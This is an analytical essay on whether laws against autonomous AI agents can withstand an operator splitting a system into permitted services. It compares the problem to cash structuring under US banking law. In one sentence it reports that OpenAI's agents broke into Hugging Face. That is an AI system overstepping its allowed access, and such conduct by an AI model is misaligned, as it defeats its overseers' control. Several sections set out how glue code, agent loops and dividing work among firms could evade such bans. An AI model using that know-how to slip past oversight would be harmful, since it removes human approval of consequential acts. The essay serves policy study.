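# Splitting an autonomous AI system into permitted services: evasion and the legal responses to it

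## What would a rule against autonomous AI agents forbid?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without human approval of each. Several researchers have proposed laws that would restrict such agents while allowing AI services, which do a bounded task on request, with limited time and resources, and then stop. For example, an AI service might translate a letter, or read a scanned receipt and return the total. But someone can connect permitted services with a little ordinary software to make a system that behaves like the forbidden agent. Some bank customers use a similar tactic when they split a large cash deposit into small ones to stay under a reporting threshold. Whether a ban on agents could withstand this kind of splitting depends first on what the ban forbids.

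### Models, services, agents and tools

Most current AI systems centre on a model. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the network performs well. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, and does nothing further on its own. Developers build systems by putting other software around it.

Some of that software consists of tools, which in engineering are functions that a model can call, such as a web search or a payment interface. (Policy writers also use the term "Tool AI" for AI that stays under human control and helps people with their own work.) Other software, the glue code, calls services in sequence, stores their results and selects the next one to call. The operator is the person or firm that runs the glue code.

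AI systems vary in how independently they act, from those that give information to a person who decides what to do with it, to those that act for days with nobody checking. Any rule against autonomous agents has to set its limit somewhere in that range.

### Drexler's services

The most developed account of a world that runs on AI services is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier writing on very advanced AI had mostly pictured a single rational agent with its own goals. Drexler started instead from how people develop AI systems and what tasks those systems perform for them. One of those tasks can be developing more AI services. When a new need arises, a development service builds another service to meet it, and the collection as a whole becomes able to do almost anything, though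 no single service can.

Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". Agents would be one of many products a customer could order, but progress would not depend on them. Even the work of using AI to improve AI would be spread across a distributed research process, without needing a single system that rewrites itself.

If services can together supply general capability, a ban on agents gives up little, and Drexler argues at length that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over services. But anyone with access to all those services also has most of what is needed to build an agent. Drexler accepts part of this. He lists the building of dangerous agents among the things that advanced services could make easier, and he calls for further study of when agent-like behaviour might emerge from them. But he maintains that a system made of many services is structured differently from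 a single agent and need not pursue any one overall aim. That claim is reasonable for services left to their separate tasks, but it is less reassuring once an operator supplies the overall aim and the software to pursue it. Drexler was writing a forecast and a design recommendation, and he drew no legal line between the two cases.

### Aguirre's three-part definition

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads "AGI", usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as Autonomous-General-Intelligence, and sees the worst danger in systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level but does nothing else.

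Aguirre's scheme regulates a system more strictly the more of the three properties it has in strong form. If a system has two, its developer would have to register before training and, before release, get approval for a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk stays within bounds. If it has all three, the developer would need a national authority's approval before training began and would have to guarantee, among other things, a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre would prohibit systems outright based on size, capping training at 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and running speed at 10^20 such operations a second. He concedes that such limits are blunt and, unless quite low, would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious harm.

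Several parts of his text cover assembled systems, some more effectively than others. His definition of strong autonomy includes a system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks without significant oversight, so a model that becomes an agent after an afternoon of writing glue code would count as autonomous from the start. Similarly, he exempts a "passive" system from strict liability (liability without proof of fault) only if it would remain passive under modest modification.

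The second place is compute accounting, where Aguirre would add up every computation that could have changed a given output, including the training of every model involved. Suppose an operator chains five separately trained models, each of which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Each model is below the cap, but their joint output, at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, is above it. This method works less well in the more common case where glue code calls one model thousands of times, because that model's training is counted only once. The count also stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so two stages with a human editor between them would be counted separately.

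The third is joint and several liability for anyone who creates or operates a system with all three properties. An injured person could recover the whole loss from any responsible party, and the parties would settle the shares among themselves. Aguirre chose it because AI products pass through long chains of suppliers, and such a chain would also produce an assembled agent.

Aguirre wants people to combine AI tools into highly general and highly capable systems in which humans can follow what the parts are doing, and he cites Drexler's services as one such design. A rule against joining services would therefore forbid the alternative he recommends. He distinguishes good composites from bad ones by whether humans control them, which a list of components would not show.

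### The case for non-agentic AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the problem is agency itself. They describe an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals, and they say its agency depends on three things: affordances (the range of actions open to it), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). They argue that the gravest risks, those of losing control of AI, require all three, so removing any one would remove most of the danger.

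The proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence of an AI agent but have no goals and almost no ability to act on the world. It would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the available observations, and an inference machine that estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system would keep no memory between queries. Its training would have a single correct solution, leaving it no room to choose answers for their effects. It could help human scientists, and it could also check the proposed actions of other AI systems and block those with too high a probability of harm.

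Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having outside software carry out the replies. They make a similar point about ordinary language models, which have no goals after their first stage of training but will pursue one when the surrounding software writes it into the prompt. As a technical guardrail, they propose that another copy of the Scientist AI estimate the harm in a question or an answer and withhold the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. They add that technical measures will not be enough without legislation, regulation and treaties, though they draft none.

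The guardrail checks individual questions and answers, but the danger here lies in the loop that links the answers, so the proposal relies on law more than its brief mention of law suggests. Still, the proposal would change the lawmaker's position. If the model has no aims of its own, then someone chose the goal and wrote the loop, and a court can look for that person. If the model had acquired goals in training, there would be no such obvious defendant.

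### What the law said in late 2026

As of October 2026, no country appears to have banned autonomous AI agents in general. The laws and bills that apply to them regulate particular uses, large models, or the terms on which agents may deal with others.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers agents under its definition of an "AI system", a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It does not define agents separately. Most duties depend on how a system is used. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and a much simpler program that sorts the same applications can be high-risk too. High-risk systems must allow for human oversight, which is less strict than requiring a human to approve each action. Separate duties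 apply to general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and regulators may also designate other models based on criteria that include autonomy and access to tools. Aguirre objects that the Act does not treat AGI as an unacceptable risk and that its prohibitions cover deployment in Europe but not development.

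The closest US federal proposal, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would widen agents' access to online platforms. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the same day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described it. The bill covers consumer agents that shop, send messages and manage accounts. Under the June draft, users of a platform with more than 50 million US customers could appoint a "custodial user agent", and the platform would have to give that agent access on the same terms as the user. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, and their agents would owe duties of care, privacy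 and record-keeping that no contract could waive.

Under one clause of the draft bill, an agent could not pass its authority to an AI system that another entity operates unless the user expressly authorised this, and the second system would then owe the same duties. This is a sensible way to keep responsibility from getting lost along a chain of systems, but it applies only where authority moves between operators. Someone who connects several services at home and keeps the authority in one program would have to register as a provider, but the clause would not restrict them because they pass no authority on. The bill also would not limit how long an agent may run or how much it may do, beyond the user's own instructions and permissions.

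The E-SIGN Act, the 2000 US law that gave electronic signatures and records legal force, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, wholly or partly without review by an individual at the time. Under the Act, a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The definition depends on the absence of human review at the time of the action, which is easy to test. But it would be far too broad for a ban, because it covers a script that reorders printer paper.

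### A sample rule

None of these texts supplies a ban that could be tested against splitting, so it helps to have one written down. The following sample rule is an illustration and is not the law anywhere: *no one may operate a system that pursues open-ended goals across many fields for long periods without human approval of its consequential acts.*

"Many fields" corresponds to Aguirre's generality, and "without human approval" to his autonomy. "Open-ended goals" follows the goal-directedness of Bengio and his colleagues. The rule does not test for intelligence, because an operator cannot easily know whether a system performs at expert level, and a court would find it even harder to tell. The rule allows a self-driving taxi because it works in one field. It also allows a research assistant that runs for a month, because the assistant asks its user before it spends money or writes to anyone.

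The wording is vague in places, and a real statute would need to define "long" and "consequential". Those terms are also the easiest to evade by splitting a system up. A system that runs for a year may look like 365 systems that each run for a day, if each run starts from the previous run's notes. A large purchase can be divided into many small ones, and work across ten fields can be divided among ten services that each handle one.

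### Model, system or conduct

A lawmaker could aim a ban on autonomous AI agents at the model, at the assembled system or at what the operator does, and splitting the system into separate services works differently against each. Suppose a firm wants software to run an online shop for six months, choosing the stock, negotiating with suppliers and paying the bills. It rents a planning service, a writing service and a payment service from three vendors and writes the code that connects them itself.

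A rule on models would not cover this firm, because each vendor's model passed whatever test applied before release and the glue code is not a model. The firm did not even have to split anything, since the parts were already separate. Aguirre proposes judging a model by what it can easily become, which would close this gap. But he notes that a very general and capable model may be hard to build in a form that nobody could easily make autonomous. If so, the test would cover the suppliers of most such models, including those whose customers only want translation.

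If the rule is about systems, the case depends on where one system ends. The firm will say that it runs a small scheduling program and that three other companies run the AI, while the regulator will say that the program and the services it calls are one system with one goal. Both descriptions are accurate, and if the statute doesn't define "system", a judge has no ground for preferring the regulator's.

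A rule on conduct is harder to escape by rearranging software, because the firm still set the goal, started the loop and let it run without approval, whoever owns the components. To escape the rule, it would also have to divide the conduct, with one company setting the goals, another running the loop and a third holding the bank account. No single company would then do everything the rule describes. A prosecutor would need an attribution rule, which decides when one party is responsible for the acts of others, and perhaps proof that the three companies made the arrangement to evade the ban.

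The sample rule combines the last two targets, since it forbids a person to *operate* a *system*. It should cover the single firm with its own glue code, provided the court counts the rented services as part of what the firm operates. It is weakest where several operators each run a piece and none is in charge of the whole.

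## How can bounded services add up to an autonomous system?

A call to an AI service usually ends within seconds or minutes, while the sample rule concerns systems that run for long periods. Glue code builds a long-running system from these short calls by making them repeatedly, a pattern engineers call the agent loop.

### The agent loop, step by step

Consider again the firm that wants software to run an online shop for six months. Its glue code needs a goal, which can be a sentence of text such as "keep the shop stocked and profitable until the end of June". It also needs stored state, meaning a record of what has happened so far: stock levels, open orders, emails from suppliers, and notes on what to try next. An ordinary file or database will hold it. The glue code then repeats one cycle:

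1. It copies the goal and the relevant part of the stored state into a prompt, along with a list of available tools (send an email, place an order, read the sales figures).
2. It sends the prompt to a model, which returns text naming an action, for example an order for 40 blue mugs.
3. It carries out that action through the matching tool.
4. It writes the result, such as the supplier's confirmation or refusal, into the stored state.
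5. It returns to the first step, unless the shop has reached its goal or the firm's time or money has run out.

Human approval, the last condition in the sample rule, fits between the second and third steps. The glue code can show the proposed action to a person and wait for an answer. Whoever writes the code decides whether to include this step.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the cycle as three short equations. Let hₜ stand for the history at step t, which begins as nothing more than a description of the task:

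aₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

In the first equation, π, in practice a language model, takes the history and returns an action aₜ. In the second, the environment E (the supplier, the bank, the website) returns an observation oₜ. The third appends the action and the observation to the history. π has no subscript t because the model is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, and only the history has changed.

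Persistence therefore comes from the stored state and the software that keeps reading it. If the firm deleted the state file overnight, the next call would have no record of the mugs. If the firm replaced the model with a competitor's, the new model could continue from the same file.

Each call can stay short because the prompt has to include only the information needed for the next decision. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, describes an extreme version called atomic decomposition, in which the model receives only the current state of a puzzle and returns one move and the resulting state. Short calls also help because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers tend to get worse as the window fills.

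The code for such a loop can be very short. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) includes the script Carlini used at Anthropic. In fewer than ten lines, it starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and starts another each time one ends, without limit. Claude Code normally stops at some point and waits for its user. Each of Carlini's new sessions began in a fresh, isolated environment with no memory of the last one, and worked out where to resume by reading progress files that earlier sessions had left.

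### Four ways to arrange the parts

Four sample arrangements cover most of the difficulties that splitting creates for a ban.

In the *invoice workflow*, a company receives bills by email. One service reads each bill and returns the supplier, the amount and the due date, and another compares these with the company's purchase orders. If they match and the amount is below a limit, the code schedules the payment. Otherwise, the bill goes to a clerk. The workflow may run for years and pay thousands of bills that nobody individually approved, but a sensible ban should not cover it, because it does a single narrow job and a programmer fixed the order of its steps in advance.

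The *single operator* is one firm that runs a general business system. Like the firm with the online shop, it writes the glue code and keeps the state, but it gives the system an open-ended goal, such as increasing the firm's profits. The system might sell mugs one month and offer bookkeeping or publish travel guides the next. This kind of operator is the clearest target of the sample rule.

In the *contract group*, several firms divide that same work. One signs up the customer and sets the goal, another runs the planning service and picks the next step, a third stores the records, and a fourth holds the bank account. Each can truthfully say it supplies one bounded function, but together they do what the single operator did.

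In the *open market*, no one assembles the services into a system. Many providers offer services at posted prices, and the software behind each service can buy from the others when an order requires something it can't provide. Suppose a customer orders a market report. The report service buys figures from one provider and a translation from another, whose software buys a check of technical terms. Each purchase ends on delivery, but the chains could grow long, and purchases could keep triggering more purchases after the first customer has left.

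| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who keeps the state | What picks the next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice workflow | The company | The company | A fixed list of steps |
| Single operator | The operator | The operator | A model that the operator's code calls |
| Contract group | The first firm | The third firm | A model that the second firm runs |
| Open market | Each buyer, for its own order | Each provider, for its own orders | Each provider's software |

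### Reliability over many steps

Even a small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is then 0.99^1000, which is about 0.004%, or one in 23,000.

The operator can improve those odds by making each call several times and taking the majority answer. With three independent tries, a step fails only if at least two go wrong. If p is the chance that one try succeeds, the step succeeds with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.9997 when p is 0.99. With five tries at the same p, at least three must go wrong, which happens in about one step in 100,000.

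| Tries per step | Success per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.004% | 1,000 |
| 3, majority | 99.97% | 74% | 3,000 |
| 5, majority | 99.999% | 99% | 5,000 |

Five tries cost five times as much as one, but they don't have to take much longer because the operator can run them at the same time.

The calculation depends on the tries failing independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. Suppose a supplier writes a delivery date as 03/04, meaning 4 March, and the model always reads it as 3 April. Asking five times gives five matching wrong answers, so a vote does not catch the error. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a problem like this, the chance of completing 1,000 steps cannot rise above about 37%, however many times the operator repeats each step. Using models from different developers may help, to the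 extent that they make different mistakes.

Real loops also differ from this arithmetic because many mistakes are recoverable. If a supplier rejects an order, the rejection goes into the stored state and the next call can correct the mistake. Voting, however, needs answers that the software can compare. Three drafts of a letter to a supplier will all be different, so there is no majority until something else judges which drafts amount to the same letter.

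### Long tasks in practice

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave voting a hard test in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading large language models (LLMs) that had to produce the whole solution themselves could manage five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

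The team, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, made separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, for every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. For each move, the system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away replies that ran too long or broke the required format, because these often came with muddled reasoning. The system finished the puzzle without a wrong move.

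Meyerson and colleagues also derived a formula for this voting, which assumes for simplicity that the right answer competes with only one wrong one. If each try is right with probability p and a step needs a lead of k votes, the chance of completing s steps is (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s). At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would complete the million moves about 34% of the time, and a lead of four about 99% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only a little more than ten times as many tries.

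In two trial runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two replies were both wrong more often than chance would predict, so the errors were not fully independent. Discarding bad replies removed only some of these double errors, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle also suited the method unusually well. The researchers wrote the winning strategy into every prompt, each step had a known right answer, and a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle. They wanted to measure how well the system carried out a known plan, and left planning mostly to later work, apart from an early trial on multiplying large numbers that they call promising. A firm running a shop has no such strategy to supply. The experiment is good evidence that the number of steps alone is no barrier, but only weak evidence about tasks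 where the plan may be wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues add that dividing a task so finely could make AI safer, because a call with a narrow purpose and a limited view is easier to confine and audit. That is plausible when the danger is a fault inside one call. It protects less against an operator with a harmful goal, because a provider who examines one call sees only a small, harmless-looking request.

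Carlini's experiment was closer to ordinary work. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. No agent directed the others. To avoid duplicate work, each session claimed a task by writing a small text file before starting.

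Carlini shaped the result without approving individual actions. He spent most of his effort on tests that showed each session whether its code was right. When the copies tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. He solved this by writing a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, so that each copy could look for faults in different files.

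The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, the programs it compiles run slowly, and new features frequently broke old ones late in the project. Carlini works for the company that sells the model, and he chose the project. However, the code is public, and Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed it independently. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Lattner was generally impressed and called it "a competent textbook implementation". Compilers come with detailed specifications and ready-made tests, which most businesses lack, so an operator who sets a system to increase profits would need another way to tell it whether it is succeeding.

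### What dividing the work costs

The contract group has the extra problem of sharing information among its parts. Kim and colleagues measured this overhead across 260 combinations of model, task and design. They used six sets of test tasks, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five designs: one agent working alone and four kinds of team. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, exchanged messages directly, or did both. Every design had the same tools and a matched computing budget.

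Teams did best on financial analysis, where different members could study revenue, costs and market news at the same time. With a coordinator, the average score rose 80.8%, from 0.349 to 0.631. Teams did worst on planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than the single agent on these tasks. In one example, a lone agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item, while a team had one member research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see. Across all the tasks, using a team lowered scores by an average of only 0.3%, despite the large differences between tasks.

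Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, since their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in held-out data, and two of the six test sets used only 20 tasks per combination. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available. If the threshold holds for newer models, adding agents should hurt performance on more tasks.

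By a measure based on records of the agents' work, teams whose members never communicated amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator checking the results. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, and teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of software teams made of AI agents, lists redundant output, a lack of variety and rising coordination overhead as the limits that earlier researchers identified in larger teams.

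These findings give a lawmaker little reason to expect that a single operator would lose performance by building a system out of services. The "single agent" in the study was a model in a loop with tools, which is what such an operator builds, and the teams struggled to beat it. The contract group could lose more, since each firm's software would work from partial information. The loss should be smaller if the firms pass the whole stored state between them, but their shared records would then be good evidence that they were running one system.

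### How much the stored state matters

Testers of AI models also have to write software around the model, called a harness. A harness does the same job as glue code, so testing the same model with different harnesses shows how much the surrounding software contributes.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The Standard harness let the model carry forward whatever notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compress older history when it grows long. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider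 Adapter harness.

The difference remained at every reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that 96.7% is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had played in the Standard harness.

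OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already examined the cause. It reported that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every move. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra point the same way.

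Both harnesses stored something, so these scores compare better memory with worse memory. The games are also small, closed worlds that behave the same way every time. Still, a regulator who judged Astra by its scores on such tasks would reach very different conclusions depending on software that is not part of the model. Part of the better memory was hidden, because ARC Prize could not read the reasoning that the adapter preserved. An assembled system may therefore keep some of its state with the model's provider, in a form that the operator cannot inspect.

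### Do services turn into agents?

These results bear on an older disagreement about Drexler's services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) summarised Drexler's case for doubting that general agents would add much, and Drexler commented on drafts of the summary. In Drexler's view, each service is specialised and short-sighted, like a translation program that works only on the text it is given. Combined services need not share a purpose, since they can compete with and criticise one another, and customers who had them would see little need for an all-purpose agent. To pursue a large aim such as curing cancer, people would use AI to help divide it into narrower tasks and would check those tasks before starting them.

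Ngo doubted that this arrangement could stay competitive. He thought many tasks do not divide cleanly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how several services would share that work. Services that need the same abilities might be more efficient if merged. Someone would also have to combine the services for each new task. An "overseer" service that could do this would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it would look much like an agent.

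He also expected businesses to remove people wherever they slowed the work down. If one AI system gave advice and another carried it out, and a chief executive could not improve on either, the company would have no reason to keep the executive. It might then give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

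The measured losses on Minecraft planning fit Ngo's view that some work is hard to divide, and the gains on financial analysis fit Drexler's view that some work benefits from division. Kim and colleagues also describe AI agents as widely adopted, which counts against Drexler's view of demand, but the tasks they tested, such as fixing a reported software fault, are far narrower than the all-purpose work he had in mind.

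The evidence suggests more clearly that adding agency takes little extra software once services are capable. Ngo imagined an overseer that developers would have to train for the job, but Carlini used a trivial loop instead. Better models improved his results. On the same project, most earlier versions of Claude could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but could not handle big programs. OpenAI's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from the surrounding software, but required only two settings that the company offers to any developer. This fits the worry of Bengio and his colleagues that outside software could turn even a goalless model into an agent. A ban that depended on controlling the software that connects services would therefore have little to regulate.

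Drexler's point about structure still matters for the law. The invoice workflow uses several services but has no general purpose, and the providers in an open market can have as many purposes as they have customers. But the single operator openly gives its services one goal, and the contract group agrees on one.

### Patchwork AGI

In an open market, general ability might also arise without anyone intending it. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", spread across a network of agents none of which is general alone. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent takes the order and sends a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first assembles a report that none of them could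 have produced alone.

They expect cost to push development in this direction because the most capable models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialist models and software that sends each job to the right one. Shared technical standards that let agents find and call one another make such networks easier to build. The change could come gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better coordinating program. It could also come without any coordinator, with agents borrowing skills from other agents or buying them in a market. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

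Tomašev and colleagues propose a hypothesis but do not test it experimentally, and one of its premises is out of date. They wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours. METR, the research organisation that measures this, gave a figure of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). If single models keep improving at that pace, one of them may become general before any network does. The argument from cost is less affected, since a cheap specialist can be worth buying even when a general model could do the job.

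Tomašev and colleagues also consider a patchwork that hires people for narrow expert tasks or physical work, while software sets the objectives and coordinates the effort. A rule that only required human involvement somewhere in the process would allow this, but the sample rule would not, because it depends on whether a person approved the consequential acts.

A patchwork would be hard to recognise because it may have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Any supply chain of human firms already meets the first half of that test, so the test depends mostly on breadth. But breadth measures capability, while the sample rule forbids the pursuit of open-ended goals. A market could be able to do almost anything while everyone in it pursued only the next sale.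 Tomašev and colleagues think that groups of agents may develop aims distinct from those of their members, as some philosophers believe corporations do. Until such an aim became visible, a prosecutor would have thousands of completed orders but nobody to charge with operating the whole system.

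## How does the law stop cash from being split to avoid a report?

A customer can split $81,000 in cash into nine deposits of $9,000, none of which looks unusual on its own. US law deals with this in two ways. Banks must add certain deposits together before deciding whether to report them, though this duty depends on what the bank knows. It is also a crime for a customer to split a sum with the intent of avoiding a report.

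### The report and its threshold

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks to move money. Under the Treasury's regulations, a bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. A deposit of exactly $10,000 does not require this report, and neither does an electronic transfer of any size. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act. It is not an accusation, and a busy restaurant's deposits may require one every week.

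The Treasury put the duty to report on the bank alone, although it could have required customers to file reports as well. This made splitting hard to prosecute at first, because if a customer kept every deposit under $10,000, neither the customer nor the bank had to file a report. Prosecutors tried general laws against concealing facts from the government, but the appeal courts disagreed about whether those laws applied. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains that Congress created a specific offence in 1986 because several of those courts did not regard splitting as a crime, which had hindered drug-money cases.

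The general reporting threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, when PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that the Treasury was considering an increase. Congress has not updated the threshold for more than 50 years, according to Senator Kennedy's office's *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025). Kennedy and Scott's STREAMLINE Act, introduced in October 2025, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) has the same figure. BillTrack50's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) still listed the Kennedy and Scott bill in committee in June 2026.

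FinCEN has lowered the threshold in a few places through temporary orders, each lasting up to 180 days. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes the latest, which runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 and covers money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers, in parts of Texas and New Mexico. These businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, because FinCEN thinks drug cartels use them to move cash. FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be splitting cash to stay under $1,000. The lower threshold catches people who had been keeping below $10,000, but they can now keep below $1,000 instead.

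### Adding deposits together

The first device is an aggregation rule, which adds separate items together before comparing them with a threshold. Under *Aggregation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if three conditions hold:

- the bank knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person", meaning the same person;
- together they come to more than $10,000, counting cash paid in and cash taken out separately;
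- they fall on one business day.

All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank, so splitting cash between branches does not avoid a report. Cash that a customer deposits at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day's total.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives an example. A man deposits $5,000 in cash in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in his employer's business account. If the bank knows he made both deposits, it must treat them as a single transaction of $11,000 and file a report, even though the money belongs to different people and neither deposit exceeds the $10,000 threshold. The report names both the man and the employer as people for whom he made the deposits.

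The words "on behalf of" cover the opposite case, in which different people deposit cash for one owner. Suppose an employee of Company A deposits $6,000 and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000 on the same day. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, even when one person owns both. The bank can set that presumption aside if the facts suggest otherwise, for example if the companies share staff and premises, or if one company repeatedly pays the other's bills from its account. Once the bank concludes that the companies are not independent, it must add their transactions together from then on.

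The bank bases this judgment on what it learns in the ordinary course of business about how the companies actually operate, which makes the test harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. FinCEN gives no formula, so two banks could reach different conclusions about the same pair of companies.

The rule does not require a bank to add Monday's deposit to Tuesday's, or a deposit at one bank to a deposit at another. If a customer sends a friend to a different branch and the bank does not know the two are connected, it does not have to combine their deposits either. Closing these gaps by aggregation alone would require every bank to know about cash deposits at every other bank, over a period with no obvious cutoff.

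### Making the purpose a crime

The second device, the structuring offence, covers the gaps because it depends on the customer's purpose. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to structure a transaction to evade the reporting requirements, to help someone else do so, or to attempt either. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The section also covers evasion of FinCEN's temporary orders, so splitting cash to stay under the $1,000 border threshold is a crime.

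The regulations define structuring broadly. According to the text reproduced by the legal research site QuickCEN, a person can structure alone or with others, through transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days". The total need not pass $10,000 at any single bank on any single day. The definition therefore has none of the aggregation rule's limits and depends instead on the person's purpose.

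The two devices give different answers for the same deposits:

| What the customer does with cash | Must a bank file a currency report? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits $5,000 and $6,000 at one bank on Monday, and the bank knows it | Yes | Yes, if the customer was trying to avoid a report |
| Deposits $9,000 at one bank on Monday and $9,000 there on Tuesday | No | Yes, with the same purpose |
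| Deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on Monday | No | Yes, with the same purpose |
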